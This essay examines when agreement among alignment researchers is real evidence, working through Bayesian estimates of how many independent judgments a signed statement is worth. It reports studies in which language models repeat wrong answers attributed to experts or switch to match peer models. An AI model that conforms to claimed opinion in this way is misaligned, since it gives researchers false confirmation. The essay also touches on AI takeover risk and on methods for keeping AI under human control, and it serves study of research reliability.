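Agreement is more convincing when it comes from people with different training, funders and interests, because they are less likely to share the same mistake. The philosopher Boaz Miller develops this idea in *When is consensus knowledge based?* He points out that researchers can agree for many reasons, such as a common enemy or bias. He thinks a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and he gives three conditions for that.

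*Social calibration* means that the researchers use words the same way and share basic assumptions and standards of evidence, so they are agreeing about the same thing. *Apparent consilience of evidence* means that their conclusion seems to rest on several different kinds of evidence. *Social diversity* means that the researchers come from varied backgrounds, so a shared interest or prejudice is unlikely to explain their agreement.

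AI safety would currently have trouble meeting each of the three conditions. Researchers use "alignment" for different goals, so two people who both say it is going well may not agree. Teams that study emergent misalignment often use the same questions and AI judges, so their results can look more independent than they are. The field also depends heavily on one funder and a few companies. The conditions can also conflict, because a group that shares enough assumptions to be well calibrated may be too uniform to notice which assumptions are wrong.

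Diversity among people who agree matters most when their interests differ. Suppose a statement says that a method works. Staff at an AI company that wants to release its product would sign it 90% of the time if the method works and 60% of the time if it doesn't, so a signature from one of them multiplies the odds that the method works by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A nonprofit researcher whose grants depend on the problem remaining open would sign 50% of the time if the method works and 5% of the time if it doesn't, so that signature multiplies the odds by 10. Conversely, a warning is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who stands to lose by giving it.

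This test requires knowing each person's employer, training and funding. Even then, people with different affiliations, in ten different countries, may all be relying on the same report. People from outside the field may agree with that report only because they don't know enough to object.

Navaie proposes a code for alignment research that would produce much of the data these tests need. It sets out eight duties for anyone who makes a safety claim. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, report failed experiments, and disclose their funding and any access to models that an outside replicator would lack. They would also commission at least one independent team to try to break each major claim, and publish the critics' reports with the original paper.

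An attempt to break a claim is the most useful of these to an outsider who suspects copying, because the critics would probably have reached a different verdict if the claim were false. It is much less useful if the critics reuse the original team's test questions. Navaie tried the scoring scheme on eight papers and reports good agreement between scorers, but this doesn't show that the code would make research more reliable. Any group that adopted the code alone would also take on burdens that its competitors avoided. Navaie stresses that following the code would make a claim easier to check but would not certify that an AI system is safe.

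### AI assistants as a shared source

Researchers who have never met may still consult the same AI assistant. If sixty people ask one model whether an argument about alignment holds up, and the model gets it wrong, all sixty may adopt the mistake. None of them will appear in the others' citations, and each may regard the answer as a private second opinion.

The assistant may also be repeating what it has heard about expert opinion. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four language models yes-or-no questions along with invented answers attributed to friends, human experts or other language models. Half of these answers were wrong. On questions about a short text, the models repeated a wrong answer 36.5% of the time when the prompt attributed it to nine experts, and 16% when it attributed it to nine other models. On moral questions, the figures were 64% and 39%.

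These results show how much evidence an assistant's agreement provides. On the questions about a text, the models were right about 89% of the time when they saw nobody else's answer. Such a model's agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.89/0.11, or about 8. If the user first mentions that nine experts believe the claim, the model will accept it 36.5% of the time even when it is false. Its agreement then multiplies the odds by at most 1/0.365, or about 2.7. A researcher who asks "most experts think this method works; are they right?" therefore gets a much weaker check than they may realise.

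Models also change their answers to match other models. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) showed a model a peer's answer that matched its own second choice. On average, the model switched 48% of the time, and it became less accurate on factual questions. It switched most often when it had been unsure and the peer seemed confident. It switched 9% of the time on a set of school science questions and 58% on graduate-level ones, so models may be especially easy to sway on questions as hard as those in alignment. Models switched more often when peers gave reasons for their answers, much as people follow advice more readily than a bare example.

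The models in both experiments are well behind today's best, which may be harder to sway, and nobody seems to have measured how often alignment researchers rely on assistants for their verdicts. To check whether agreement came from an assistant, one could ask researchers which models they consulted and what they typed. One could then ask the same model the question again without mentioning anyone's opinion, and once more after claiming that experts believe the opposite. If its verdict changes to match the claimed opinion, its agreement is not evidence. If the verdict stays the same, it is some evidence, but it counts only once, however many researchers asked for it. Many researchers will have used an assistant only to tidy their prose, so a simple count of users would overstate the problem.

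### Two hundred signatures

Researchers disagree about whether alignment is solved. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen* quotes Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI, who said before an earlier series of Hinton Lectures in Toronto that "this issue of alignment is not solved". Forbes Australia reported that Christiano, speaking at the lectures in November 2026, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Others, such as Dalrymple, have been far more hopeful.

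Suppose this changes, and 200 researchers from ten institutions sign a statement saying that a certain training method will keep AI systems under human control even when they are much more capable than people. The table gives two possible histories of the statement, with the same signatories in both.

| Test | Copied history | Tested history |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the claim | 188 signers rely on one company's report, or on posts and AI summaries of it. The other 12 reran the company's own tests. | Each institution relies on experiments that it designed and ran itself. |
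| Verdicts before discussion | Nobody recorded any. | Fourteen institutions recorded a verdict before seeing the others'. Ten said the method works and four said it doesn't. |
| Timing | 150 signers announced their support within ten days of a famous researcher's post. | Support grew over two years as each institution finished its experiments. |
| Removing the company's report | Nothing is left. | Nine institutions' experiments are left. |
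| Different employers and funders | Ten institutions in several countries | The same ten institutions |

The last row is the same in both histories, so someone who looked only at the signers' affiliations couldn't tell which history was true. The four institutions that found against the method aren't on the list because their staff didn't sign. An outsider would learn about them only by asking who had tested the method and declined to sign.

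To estimate what the signatures are worth, suppose that the method is equally likely to work or fail, and that each separate assessment is right 70% of the time. In the copied history, the company's report puts the odds at 7 to 3. The 12 people who reran its tests would all have noticed the same 30% of mistakes, so the fact that they found none raises the odds to 10 to 3. The other 188 add nothing. The whole list is worth about 1.4 independent judgments, meaning that 1.4 assessors who judged separately and agreed would produce the same odds. (With correlated numerical estimates, the formula for the effective number of judgments plays the same role.)

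In the tested history, the four unfavourable verdicts cancel four of the ten favourable ones. The remaining six give odds of (7/3)⁶, or about 161 to 1, so the list provides as much evidence as six independent favourable judgments.

This is too generous, because none of the institutions could test the method on the systems that the statement is about. If it fails, it might fail only in systems more capable than any that exist now, and then every experiment would look just as it would if the method worked. Let b be the chance of this, given that the method fails. If the odds would otherwise be L to 1, they fall to

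1 / (b + (1 − b)/L) to 1.

| Chance that a failure would escape every present test | Odds in the copied history | Independent judgments | Odds in the tested history | Independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 to 1 | 1.4 | 161 to 1 | 6.0 |
| 1% | 3.3 to 1 | 1.4 | 62 to 1 | 4.9 |
| 5% | 3.0 to 1 | 1.3 | 18 to 1 | 3.4 |
| 20% | 2.3 to 1 | 1.0 | 4.9 to 1 | 1.9 |

All the inputs are invented, and the results depend heavily on the 70% figure. But the tested history gives stronger evidence than the copied one in every row, and in both histories 200 signatures are worth six judgments or fewer. If failures have a 5% chance of escaping every current test, an outsider who can establish that the history was the tested one can be about 95% sure that the method works, compared with 75% for the copied history.

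More signatures or institutions would barely improve on that 95%. As long as the chance of an undetectable failure is 5%, the odds can never exceed 20 to 1, even if a thousand institutions test the method separately and all approve it. To be 99% sure, an outsider would need that chance to be about 1% or lower. Researchers could lower it only with better evidence that results from today's systems carry over to more capable ones.
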